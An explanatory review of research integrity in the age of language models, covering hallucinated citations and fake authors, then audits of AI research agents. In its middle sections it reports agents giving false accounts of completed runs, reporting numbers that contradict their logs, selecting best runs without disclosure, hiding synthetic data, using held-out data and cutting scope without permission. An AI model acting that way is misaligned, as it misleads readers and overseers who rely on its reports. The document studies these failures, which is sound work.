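Most papers with unmatched references have only a few of them. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references were unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched rose by 0.1 points. The increase seems to come more from many authors accepting a few suggested references unchecked than from a few authors submitting wholly generated bibliographies.

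Rates were highest in the social sciences and computer science, and in papers by one author or a small team. The last authors had usually published much less before 2023 than last authors on similar papers, but by 2025 they had largely caught up. Zhao and colleagues worry that language models have made careless authors prolific. Some of this catching up would have happened anyway, because people who had barely begun to publish in 2022 had more room to increase their output.

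They also found that authors named in hallucinated citations were 22% less likely than those in real ones to match anyone's publication record. Those who did match had 69% more publications and 58% more citations than authors in comparable real references, and were 6.4 percentage points more likely to have a male name. These results depend on software to tell apart people with the same name and to guess gender from first names. The same papers also tended to cite prominent authors in their genuine references, so the effect on scientific credit may extend well beyond invented works.

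Manuscripts that arXiv rejected had 4.5 times the hallucination rate of those it accepted, but an estimated 78.8% of non-existent citations still got through moderation. This isn't very surprising, since arXiv's moderators don't normally check reference lists.

Journals do send papers to reviewers, but they seem to have caught an even smaller share of hallucinated citations. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and 85.3% of the hallucinated citations remained. That figure excludes any preprints that journals rejected because of their references, so it may somewhat understate how many journals catch. The highest-impact journals had lower rates of hallucinated citations, but across the broad middle, impact had no clear relation to the rate.

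### How many papers have at least one?

Even a low error rate adds up over a whole bibliography. If each reference has probability $p$ of being false, independently of the others, a list of $n$ references contains at least one false one with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.02$ and 40 references, this is 55%. With arXiv's rate of 0.39%, it is about 14%. The real share is likely lower because errors cluster, since someone who takes one reference from a chatbot without checking it has probably taken others.

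In the best-known scan of a conference, by GPTZero, the hallucinated citations were clustered in relatively few papers. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, describes a check of 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. It lists 100 hallucinated citations in 51 papers, although the heading of its table gives the number of papers as 53. If the 100 errors had been spread at random across the papers checked, they would have landed in about 99 different papers. One paper had 15, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*.

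Some of the errors are obvious. One reference credits a real paper on web agents to "John Doe and Jane Smith", another lists its authors as "Firstname Lastname and Others", and several have identifiers that end in "XXXX". At least three reviewers had read each paper that contained these errors. Other errors are harder to spot because the reference has a plausible title, plausible authors and a real conference.

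GPTZero sells the checker it used, so it had an interest in finding many flawed citations, though its staff reviewed every flagged citation by hand. The claim that the tool catches 99 out of 100 flawed citations also comes from the company. The examples are public, so anyone can look them up.

GPTZero's list covers about 1% of the papers it scanned. Russinovich and colleagues found at least two likely hallucinated references in roughly one in twenty NeurIPS 2025 papers, and about the same rate at USENIX Security, a computer-security conference. The figures may differ mostly because GPTZero listed only cases that its staff had confirmed, while Russinovich and colleagues counted likely ones. Their scan cost about four cents per paper at one conference, so cost is not a strong reason to skip the check.

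*HalluCitation Matters* (2026) reports nearly 300 affected papers among 17,842 from three computational-linguistics conferences and their workshops in 2024 and 2025, or about 1.7%.

### What models produce when asked for references

Models get far more references wrong in tests where nobody corrects their output. An early study cited in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* found that GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its citations and GPT-4 fabricated 18%. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 later models across 40 research fields and found that they invented between 14% and 95% of their citations. These rates may not apply to newer models.

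*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* covers ten models and nearly 70,000 citations. No model gave a formal citation in 3,030 responses unless the prompt asked for one. When at least three models produced the same citation, it was accurate 95.6% of the time, compared with 16.5% without this filter. Agreement between models therefore seems a useful check, but it probably favours famous papers, which models reproduce more accurately, and would discard many real but obscure works.

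Hallucinated citations kept increasing until the end of the audit's data, while search tools were spreading. Search should help, since it lets a model copy a database entry instead of recalling it. The audit isn't a fair test of this, because it doesn't record which authors used search or how many people started using language models at the same time. A better test would give the same model the same writing task with and without search.

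### Does the source support the sentence?

A reference can pass all of these checks without supporting the claim it is cited for. To find out whether Harmon and Liddell's article supports the claim about unbalanced classes, someone has to obtain it, find the relevant passage and compare that passage with the sentence that cites it. This takes much longer than matching a title, and the answer is often a matter of degree. For instance, the article might show that gating helps with unbalanced sets of leaf photographs, while the paper cites it for unbalanced data in general.

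Kim and colleagues' benchmark doesn't cover real citations attached to claims they don't support, because checking for them requires the full text. Zhao and colleagues believe such mismatches are more common than invented titles, but their audit didn't measure them, and they call reliable detection an open problem. The hallucination rates above therefore don't measure how often real references mislead readers.

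Citations that don't support a paper's claims may be more common when a language model writes the paper. A system that adds citations after writing the prose, as The AI Scientist did in 2024, could pick works that are only on the right topic. People also cite papers they haven't read, so a proper study would need to compare generated papers with human ones.

A reference that supports no specific claim is even harder to define, because a general citation in an introduction may just point readers to background. Such citations become suspicious when a paper has many of them and never discusses any.

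### Invented and borrowed authors

Sometimes a model makes up the paper's own author. Maiberg (2026) reports in *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing* that researchers from Samsung and the University of Warsaw noticed that language models reuse the same names for fictional experts. Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen, for example, often appear together as volcano experts, podcast hosts or co-authors.

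*The Ghost Couple* (2026), a preprint, identifies 1,655 records on Zenodo, a research repository run by CERN, under names that the researchers classified as invented. They acknowledge that some of these names may belong to real people. Somebody registered the records automatically over 60 days, with backdated publication dates and the names of journals that don't exist. All of the records have valid DOIs, because anyone with a free Zenodo account can get one. A checker that only looks up the DOI would therefore accept a citation to any of them.

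Other publishers put real scientists' names on papers they didn't write. Alan Said, a computer scientist at the University of Gothenburg, learned from a Google Scholar alert that his name was on a paper he had never seen. He told Times Higher Education that it was obviously AI-generated. 机器之心's *恶劣骗局！AI垃圾论文乱加大佬作者* (2026), a Chinese account of the magazine's investigation from November 2026, reports that he complained to the journal's domain registrar. The paper stayed online, but the journal replaced his name with someone else's and changed the name again two days later.

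Said found two sister journals with the same editor-in-chief. One had published dozens of papers under the names of well-known researchers, including Fei-Fei Li, Christopher Manning and Stuart Russell. Jure Leskovec of Stanford confirmed he hadn't written the one attributed to him. All three journals registered their websites in 2026 but displayed archives going back years. They charge authors fees, and Times Higher Education suggested they use famous names to attract paying PhD students. The journals didn't reply to the magazine.

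Diomidis Spinellis, a software engineer in Athens, had the same experience in December 2023. He downloaded the whole journal and examined its 53 least-cited articles, at least 48 of which appeared to be AI-generated. The paper published under his name collected three citations within months. Anyone checking those citations would find a real article with a working DOI and a real professor's name.

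### Penalties, and whether a bad reference means bad science

In 2025, NeurIPS told its reviewers to flag hallucinated references. According to Shmatko and colleagues, NeurIPS policy allows the conference to reject a paper or revoke its acceptance over such references, and ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, has a similar rule. Kim and colleagues report that ICLR 2026 ran an automated checker and rejected papers with confirmed hallucinations, though the conference acknowledged a significant rate of false alarms.

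The 2026 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics went further and rejected over 100 papers it had already accepted, after its final checks found that they cited non-existent literature. Software flagged the references, and senior members of the programme committee confirmed each one. The rule applies whether a person or a model wrote the reference, so the organisers do not have to prove which.

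In May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked model output. After the ban, arXiv will take an author's papers only if a peer-reviewed venue has accepted them. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer-science section, said that the evidence must be "incontrovertible", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Such evidence includes hallucinated references and comments left by the model, such as a reminder to fill in the real numbers, according to CERN Courier (2026). Research-integrity experts welcomed the ban in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), but warned that arXiv may be unable to police it at scale. Their concern is reasonable, given how many hallucinated references got past arXiv's moderators before.

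The NeurIPS board was more lenient about the papers in GPTZero's scan. In a statement quoted in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* (Goldman, 2026), it said that incorrect references do not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. An author may have known the right source, given a model a partial description of it and asked for a formatted entry. One team whose paper was in the scan told GPTZero that they had made a mistake in generating a reference, and they supplied the real article they had meant to cite.

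The board's position annoyed some researchers. Jessica (2026) mocks it in the title of her blog post, *machine learning research is not serious research*, and asks what readers can infer from one hallucinated reference about the quality of the rest of the paper.

The board is right that a network's measured accuracy doesn't depend on the bibliography. But a false reference shows that nobody checked that entry, and any claim that relies on it is left without support. One garbled entry is weak evidence of anything worse, but fifteen in one paper would be a good reason to ask for the code and logs.

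The high hallucination rate in manuscripts that arXiv rejected is limited evidence that false references go along with other faults, because arXiv's screening software looks for unusual bibliographies, among other things. The Decoder points out that GPTZero didn't check whether the flagged papers had other errors. Finding out would require examining their experiments.

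## Were the reported experiments run, and do the results match?

Auditors have compared agents' manuscripts with the underlying code, logs and result files. They found that some manuscripts describe experiments that were never run, report numbers that don't match the logs, present the best of many attempts without mentioning the rest, or draw conclusions that their data don't support.

### Early warnings

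The developers of The AI Scientist were the first to warn, in 2024, that it sometimes made up results. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (Beel, Kan and Baumgart, 2025) assessed the system independently, and noted that its most positive reviewers had relied on Sakana's own information without trying the system. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reports that Beel and colleagues found manuscripts with hallucinated numerical results, and experiments that did not support the stated conclusions.

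For *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) collected 201 research tasks from machine-learning workshops and tested six language models and a coding agent. The models were good at producing coherent ideas and well-structured papers, but in about 80% of cases the coding agents produced "fabricated or invalidated experimental results".

The 80% figure combines invented results with results that were invalid for other reasons, so the rate of fabrication in those cases could be much lower. It covers experiments by coding agents that used models from early 2025, not every paper written for the 201 tasks.

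### An audit of 135 papers

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) audits newer models in more detail. Ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, proposed unpublished follow-ups to 15 of their own papers in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. One proposal was to find out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails.

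Nine agents attempted all 15 problems. Each agent received the original paper with its code and data. It had internet access and no time limit, and could resume work for up to five rounds. Each agent had to submit a follow-up paper with its code and logs.

The integrity audit used a separate list of criteria for each problem. In one plasma-physics task, the agent had to write down its model in a timestamped plan before the validation runs, report every value it had planned to test, and compute its results instead of typing them into the code. Numbers in the paper had to be traceable to the logs. The agents could read all these rules before they started.

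GPT-6 Astra, which was also one of the nine models tested, judged each paper four times. A criterion counted as met if the model judged it met at least three times, and a paper passed only if it met every criterion. Of the 135 papers, 21 passed. The table shows how many of each agent's 15 papers passed and how many had each of the three most common faults.

| Model | Passed | Paper and code differ | Numbers contradict the evidence | False claims of completed work |
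|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 12 | 14 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 15 | 12 | 9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 15 | 13 | 9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 13 | 13 | 9 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| All | 21 | 90 | 85 | 68 |

A paper could be counted under more than one fault. Lee and colleagues also recorded 23 papers whose agents had used held-out data (data reserved for the final test) during development, 21 with misleading comparisons or conclusions, and 15 that misreported a baseline's results. Only two presented results as computed when the agent had typed them into the code.

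The pass mark was strict because a paper had to meet every integrity criterion, and the judges' released records, which Alfaqeeh and colleagues re-analysed, contain about 18 criteria per paper. If an agent met each one with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, only $0.95^{18}$, or about 40%, of its papers would pass.

When Lee and colleagues lowered the pass mark to 90% of the criteria, 31 papers passed, all from the same three agents. Papers from the other six agents met 54% to 67% of the criteria on average, so they weren't failing on just one or two technicalities.

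Lee and colleagues describe the papers that failed the audit as "not honest". This suggests an intent to deceive, which the audit didn't measure. A paper fails if its code differs from its methods section, whether the agent hid the difference or lost track of it.

### What the failures look like

The released records show how a claim of completed work can be false without any obvious lie. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two settings, but its launch script included only one setting. The agent then wrote a program to check that all the experiments had finished, but based it on the script's list instead of the original plan. The program reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned experiments had never started. The agent kept relying on this check in its later reviews.

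Some false claims do little harm. In another task, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote that all of its main methods had run with ten random seeds, but one baseline had run only once. That baseline always gives the same answer, so nine more runs would have changed nothing. Lee and colleagues counted this as a failure to check the task's requirements, but did not treat it as evidence that the reported runs were made up.

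Reported numbers may not match the record even when the experiments were run. One manuscript gives the result of an encoder (part of a neural network) as 0.1000. This value appears 24 times in the agent's files, but Alfaqeeh and colleagues' annotators judged that none of those entries was the result the sentence describes. About four in five of the unsupported numbers they found were, like this one, real values from the wrong experiment, metric or run.

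An agent may also measure the wrong thing. *gwBenchmarks* (2026), a test of agents on gravitational-wave astronomy, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.3 Codex used measures resembling the mean absolute error where the task required ones based on the root-mean-square error:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |e_i|, \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e_i^2}.$$

Root-mean-square error gives large errors more weight than mean absolute error does. If four predictions are off by 1, 1, 1 and 9, the mean absolute error is 3 and the root-mean-square error is about 4.6. The mean absolute error is never the larger of the two, so a reader who mistakes it for the root-mean-square error may overestimate the method's accuracy but won't underestimate it.

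In a plasma task, Claude Opus 4.8 drew a conclusion that its own data contradicted. The task allowed a relative error of at most 5% on each of nine frequencies. For the lowest, the agent's simulation gave 0.234 instead of 0.25, an error of 6.4%. But the agent divided every error by the largest frequency, about 0.98, instead of by the corresponding frequency. It therefore reported a maximum error of 1.73% and declared the result well under 5%. In a final audit, it confirmed that the 1.73 prepared for its manuscript matched the log, but it did not correct the calculation.

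Many of the agents' checks concerned the form of the document. Claude Opus 4.8 searched one paper for compilation errors, leftover placeholders and stale phrases, then announced that every check had passed. It later found that a table listed only 17 of the 27 features the paper claimed. In another paper, it had found no unresolved cross-references because the program it needed to read the PDF wasn't installed. It found six when it counted them by another method.

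Lee and colleagues examined the records of 64 submissions and found what they call lenient self-verification in 58 of them. In 34, an agent recognised that it had missed a requirement but reported the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution instead of fixing it. In 21, an agent reduced the scope of the work without permission. The team chose these categories in advance, and three members checked examples that Claude Opus 5 had proposed, so the counts don't rule out other causes.

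An agent's longer runs did not clearly meet more of the integrity criteria than its shorter ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro typically worked on a problem for 19.5 hours and never passed the audit, while GPT-6 Astra took 1.3 hours.

### The best of many runs

A paper can mislead even if every number in it comes from a real run, because it may leave out other runs. Suppose an agent uses a new method to train the same network 20 times, and chance alone makes the accuracy vary with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The best of the 20 runs will be about 1.9 points above the average. If the agent compares that run with a single run of the baseline, it will probably report an improvement even if the new method has no effect.

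Agents did something close to this in InnovationEval, a 2026 case study by Owen that Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe. The agents launched many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. They mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show they were aware of it. Without the selection that the task did not allow, little of the claimed improvement remained.

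The awareness in the transcripts makes this look worse than a copying error. But an agent whose task is to get the best score may treat repeated attempts as legitimate, and people in machine-learning competitions do much the same. The fault is presenting the score as evidence that the method is better.

An agent's choices can inflate the statistical significance of a result. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) presents a method for detecting when this happens and correcting the p-value if it does. In one application, which used data from David Card and Alan Krueger's study of the minimum wage, the agents seemed to choose partly by what they considered sensible, not purely by what gave a significant result.

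Claude showed little sign of selective behaviour in one test. The researchers repeated the test with the data's variable names, scales, years and proper nouns changed, in case Claude had behaved this way because it recognised the source. They concluded that selective behaviour depends on both the model and the context, and warned that their results do not establish that Claude models are resistant to it.

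### How much depends on the auditor and the instructions

An obvious weakness of *Into the Unknown* is that GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and the best performer, since language models sometimes favour text like their own. The judge's decisions also varied somewhat between runs. In a test where it judged 52 submissions four times each, its four judgments agreed on whether the paper passed the integrity audit for 86.5% of submissions. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, the figure was 69.2%.

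Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the submissions again under the same rules. It ranked OpenAI's agents, Anthropic's agents and the open models in the same order as GPT-6 Astra had, which is some evidence against favouritism, though the sample is too small to rank individual agents reliably. Claude also passed twice as many papers as GPT-6 Astra. If the number of passes doubled across the whole benchmark, 93 of the 135 papers would still fail.

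Lee and colleagues also compared their grading with the scientists' opinions of three papers for each problem. The two matched completely on whether a paper had met the goal of the follow-up, and on roughly 80% of the major weaknesses that the grading covered. This agreement supports the scientific criteria, but it is weaker evidence for the integrity audit because the researchers did not ask the scientists whether the numbers came from the logs.

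The number of violations an evaluation finds can depend heavily on its standard of proof. *ResearchFlow-Eval* (2026) tests agents on research projects that involve several claims, and has eight integrity checks, including checks for experiments that the agent never ran and for claims that go beyond the analysis. A check counts against the agent only if there is independently verifiable evidence of a violation. Suspicions become notes for a reviewer, and incomplete evidence leads to a verdict of "indeterminate", but neither affects the score. Only one check was triggered across all the scored projects.

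The standard of proof may not explain the whole gap, because the tasks also differ. But *Into the Unknown* required the agent to show that its paper matched its work, while *ResearchFlow-Eval* required the auditor to prove that it did not. The 84% failure rate in *Into the Unknown* is therefore best read as the share of papers that a careful reader could not accept as they stood, not the share that contained invented results. However, 85 of the papers had a more serious problem than missing documentation, because their numbers contradicted the evidence.

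The wording of the prompt can also affect whether agents disclose synthetic data. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) compared agents under two prompts, with 63 runs each. Under the prompt that pressed them to complete the task, agents generated synthetic data in 57.1% of runs and failed to disclose it in 20.6% of all runs. Without that pressure, they generated synthetic data almost as often (55.6%) but failed to disclose it in only 3.2% of all runs.

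The AI Scientist's developers did not publish a before-and-after count like this one when they changed their writing prompt. The count suggests that a gentler instruction mostly changes what agents disclose. That is still a large benefit, because readers can discount data they know are synthetic. Undisclosed cases fell from 13 runs to 2, and with counts this small the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

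### Do newer models do better?

The best evidence comes from comparing models by the same company within *Into the Unknown*, because they worked on the same problems in the same scaffold. Six papers by GPT-5.6 Sol passed the integrity audit, compared with 11 by GPT-6 Astra. No papers by Claude Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 passed, but 4 by Opus 5.5 did. Papers containing numbers that contradicted the evidence fell from 14 with Opus 5 to 5 with Opus 5.5.

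The improvement was not steady. Claude Opus 5 met 59.5% of the integrity criteria, fewer than Opus 4.8's 65.3%, even though it did better on the scientific ones. From one generation to the next, then, a model may get better at research without getting better at describing what it did. The audit included no Google model, and its comparisons between companies reflect differences in scaffolds as well as models.

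*MLR-Bench* and *Into the Unknown* set different tasks and counted different things, so their figures of 80% and 84% don't show that nothing improved between 2025 and 2026. In *Into the Unknown*, the gap between the best agent and the worst is much larger than the gap between those two averages.

Passing the integrity audit also doesn't make a paper good. None of the 135 papers, including GPT-6 Astra's 11, met all the scientific conditions the scientists had set. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol found that its method for modelling metals missed its efficiency target and did worse than the baseline on all three additional materials. It stopped trying to improve the method and wrote a paper about these results. Lee and colleagues count this as a failure to backtrack, but a reader of such a paper would at least know that the method had not worked.

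### Human papers have errors too

People also publish results that nobody can reproduce, and leave out experiments that didn't work. In psychology, a program called statcheck recomputes p-values from the other statistics in a paper. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a 2016 study that ran it on roughly a quarter of a million p-values. About half of the papers had at least one p-value that didn't fit the other statistics. As in the *Into the Unknown* audit, a single fault was enough for a paper to be counted.

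The two rates aren't comparable. Statcheck detects only numbers that disagree with each other within a paper, while the audits of agents compare papers with the files behind them, which journals rarely have for human work. Many of the inconsistencies statcheck finds could be typing errors, and a paper with entirely invented data could pass the check.

None of these studies applied the same audit to papers by people and by agents, so it is unknown how much of the 84% is peculiar to language models. Human authors would probably fail some of the criteria too, since few researchers keep a timestamped plan and a log entry for every number. Lee and colleagues could have made this comparison by asking scientists to pursue some of the same 15 directions under the same rules, though each paper might have taken months.

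The objection is strongest for selective reporting, which was common long before agents existed, and weaker for experiments that never took place. A scientist who reports such an experiment has usually committed deliberate fraud, while Claude Fable 5 reported its missing runs as complete because of a faulty list. A university can investigate and punish the scientist, but an error like the agent's will recur in every project that uses the same faulty check until someone compares the list with the plan.

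## Could someone else carry out the method?

Lee and colleagues could compare each paper in their audit with the agent's files. Most readers have only the paper and whatever its authors released, so they can test a result only by trying to reproduce it.

### What a repeatable method needs

If the LeafSort-40 experiment were real, an outsider repeating it would need the dataset version, the split between training and test images, the settings and the code. She would need the code because a description in words usually fits several different programs. Even then, without the random seeds, her result would probably differ slightly from the lab's 84.6%. She would also need to know the hardware, the version of every software library and the exact command that started the run, since a repository may contain dozens of scripts with several options each.

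People use "reproduce" for at least three activities. Rerunning the authors' code on their data shows whether that code produces the reported number, but it repeats any mistake in the code. Reimplementing the method means writing new code from the description, which tests whether the text is complete and whether the result holds when another programmer makes the choices. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had agents do this for social-science results, using only the methods and data. Confirming a finding means testing it on new data. If the lab had photographed each species of leaf against a different background, a network might learn the backgrounds. It would score 84.6% in every rerun and do badly on anyone else's photographs.

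### How often people manage it

Papers written by humans often fail this test. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 study in which Raff tried to reproduce 255 machine-learning papers without using the authors' code and succeeded with 162, or 64%. Papers written by language models should be compared with that figure, not with 100%.

Part of the reason is that papers leave things out. In the PaperBench benchmark, agents replicate 20 papers from ICML 2024, a machine-learning conference, without access to the authors' code. The benchmark's developers worked with the original authors to break each replication into a long list of small requirements, which graders check one by one. Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *The Last Human-Written Paper*, took these lists for 23 papers and asked how many of the 8,921 requirements a reader could meet from the PDF alone.

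A language model compared the text of each PDF with each requirement and labelled the information sufficient, partial or absent. It had to cite the passage that supported its decision. By this count, the PDFs fully specified 45.4% of the requirements, partly specified 50.2% and omitted 4.4%. They fully specified 37.3% of the requirements for writing the code, 50.5% of those for running it and 60.6% of those for analysing the results. For obtaining the data, the figure was only 5.4%. The median paper scored 45.3%, so a few careless papers can't explain the low total.

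If the information was incomplete, the model also labelled what was missing. Missing hyperparameters made up 26.2% of these labels, vague descriptions 21.9%, and details given only as a cross-reference 13.4%. There were about twice as many labels as incomplete requirements, so many requirements had more than one gap.

The 45.4% is a rough figure. Half of the requirements were rated "partial", and a more lenient judge could have rated many of them higher. Liu and colleagues also propose replacing the paper with a structured format, the Agent-Native Research Artifact, so a large gap helps their argument. The count also excludes any code the authors released, where a reader could look up many of the missing settings. Still, only a very lenient judge would find these PDFs complete, and they describe work by human researchers. A model that writes an incomplete methods section is therefore reproducing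 a flaw in the papers it imitates.

### Rerunning code that already works

Agents have become very good at rerunning working code. In CORE-Bench, an agent gets the code and data of a published study and must report values that the code should produce. In the hardest version, it gets a README file but no instructions for setting up the environment or starting the run. The benchmark's developers reported in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that a new scaffold submitted by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini did far better than their own, especially after they fixed some grading errors.

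*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) then examined the agents' logs. The researchers found 15 errors in the tasks, and 20 tasks where an agent could take a shortcut, such as reading the answer from a file already in the repository. These flaws had been hard to see while agents were too weak to reach them. On a corrected set of 39 tasks, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100%, and several running on OpenAI's models failed one task each (97.4%). Scores were also high on 19 further tasks, mostly from physics, engineering and economics.

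The scaffold made a big difference. GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of the 39 tasks in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own scaffold, and 51.3% in the scaffold that came with the benchmark. This is another reason not to generalise from the study by Ríos-García and colleagues, in which performance hardly differed between the two scaffolds.

Agents can also help people with this work. Nadgir and colleagues ran a small randomised experiment with 20 papers from machine learning and social science, and people who worked with an agent finished in about half the time. The time saved was probably greater, because a fifth of the sessions without an agent reached the three-hour limit before the person finished.

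However, CORE-Bench includes only studies whose code someone had already managed to run, so a perfect score covers less than it seems to.

### Reproducing papers as their authors left them

*RECLAIM* doesn't limit its sample to papers with working code. Salunkhe and colleagues chose 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025 and grouped them by what the authors had released. For each paper, they decided in advance which result an agent had to reproduce, how close it had to get, and a limit on computing time. One paper, for example, reports 79.42% accuracy on a set of satellite images, and the agent had to come close enough to that number in an experiment it ran itself. Claude Sonnet 5 graded the attempts from the logs and output files instead of the agents' reports, and its verdicts agreed fairly well with those of human graders.

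| What the authors released | Share of 687 NeurIPS 2025 papers | Results reproduced by the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 33% | 41% |
| Code and data, but no trained model | 44% | 27% |
| No code | 13% | 15% |

The shares come from a language model's classification of a larger sample. The other 10% of papers had no experiments or relied on material that outsiders could not get.

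The test left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of cost. The four agents ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-27B, MiniMax-M2.7 and Muse Spark 1.2, and each tried each paper once. Stronger models would probably reproduce more. The 15% also can't be compared fairly with Raff's 64%, because the papers and the standard of success were different and no person attempted these 100 papers under the same conditions. In 76 of the 400 attempts, the agent followed the method faithfully and still got a number outside the tolerance. The agent may have made a subtle mistake, the seeds or hardware may have shifted the result, or the published number may be wrong.

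Computing time was rarely the obstacle, since failed attempts used only 29% of their budget on average. The most common mistake, made in 63 attempts, was writing the method from its description without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Of the 73 successful attempts, 58 ran the authors' own main script, compared with 160 of the 299 labelled failures.

Some software packages also had no ready-made version for the processors in the team's computing cluster. DeepSeek-V4-Flash rebuilt one such package from its source code. On another paper, it substituted its own version without testing it, and the auditor disqualified the result. For seven papers, a setting had a different value in the released files than in the paper's text.

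The agents often misjudged whether they had succeeded. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 reproductions, but the auditor confirmed 10 of them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19, but the auditor found 27. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) therefore treats an agent's final message as insufficient evidence of success and has the agent keep a separate record for each result it tries to match.

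Access to code and data seems to matter in other fields too. In *ClaroAI-Bench*, an agent reproduced 20 of 33 computational papers in biomedicine, and papers with accessible data and code scored 2.9 times as high as restricted ones. But people who share their code and data may also work more carefully, and such comparisons can't separate the effect of that care from the effect of sharing.

The stronger models Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also fell short of the ceiling on the tasks in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), and did worse on more recent papers. The researchers speculate that this is because the models' training data contains less about recent work and because recent work tends to need more computing power. If the first explanation is right, an agent's success with an older paper is weaker evidence that the paper is complete, because the agent may be filling the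 gaps from memory.

### Two papers with working code

A paper can come with code that reproduces all its results and still be bad. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two examples. The researchers gave agents the central questions of two papers that people had submitted to NeurIPS 2026, one paper's question to each agent. The papers weren't public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Each paper's original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

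The first question, from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was whether one can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers set during training. The second, from the University of Toronto, was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The agent had to design a detector that warns when new data make TabPFN less accurate, but not when the data have changed harmlessly.

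Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in a scaffold called OpenClaw. Each had six days, 3,000 dollars' worth of model use, graphics processors for experiments and full web access. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable rewrite. Of the 11 colleagues of the team who answered a question about it beforehand, 9 had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

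The agents also dropped claims that failed. In the personality project, the agent gave up its planned headline finding after an early test showed no effect. It adopted another claim, then later gave a rival method the same amount of training and found that the claim no longer held. In the TabPFN project, a test on a second model seemed to reverse the agent's negative conclusion, which would have made a more exciting paper, but the agent checked the statistics and found an error.

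According to Kirgis and colleagues, a single script reproduced every result. They read the model's raw output and all the code and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. Subagents, to which the main agent delegated work, misreported results five times, but the main agent had been told to double-check them and caught every case.

This is a surprising contrast with *Into the Unknown*, where none of Opus 4.8's 15 papers passed the integrity audit. Kirgis and colleagues were looking for deception, while Lee and colleagues failed a paper for any mismatch with its files, so some of the difference comes from their different standards. The instruction to double-check may have helped too, but with only two papers, it is hard to know.

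The original authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personality paper got a 2 and the TabPFN paper a 1.

David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, objected to how it measured traits. The agent had trained a model on text typical of a trait, such as cheerfulness, and then counted how many of the model's words were on a list of cheerful words. A model can do well on this measure just by picking up vocabulary. He also thought the agent had no good reason for choosing its five traits, and he couldn't see a use for its method. Running the agent's script again would reproduce the word counts exactly, but that wouldn't make them a better measure of personality.

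Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the TabPFN paper, pointed out that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, seen that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. He called this a "proof by example" fallacy. He also couldn't tell which detector had produced one of the tables, because the main text and an appendix describe different ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the agent's own detector scored 0.76 on artificially altered data and 0.60 on real data.

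Both faults are structural, because the first paper's measurements don't support its claim about personality and the second paper's experiments don't support its claim that detection is impossible. Nguyen did praise the honest account of limitations in the TabPFN paper.

Kirgis and colleagues trace the poor quality to five habits: misjudging what would be publishable, responding unimaginatively to design flaws, sticking with failed approaches, using time and money badly, and forgetting instructions. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and didn't change direction in the remaining 110. Each agent spent less than half of its model budget, and both exceeded the conference's page limit, which alone would have led to rejection.

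The team repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex to check whether the scaffold had caused the problems. The agent used its whole budget in just over two days. It recorded its hypotheses in advance, used a real dataset and reported a negative result honestly, but its experiments were again too small and it contributed nothing new.

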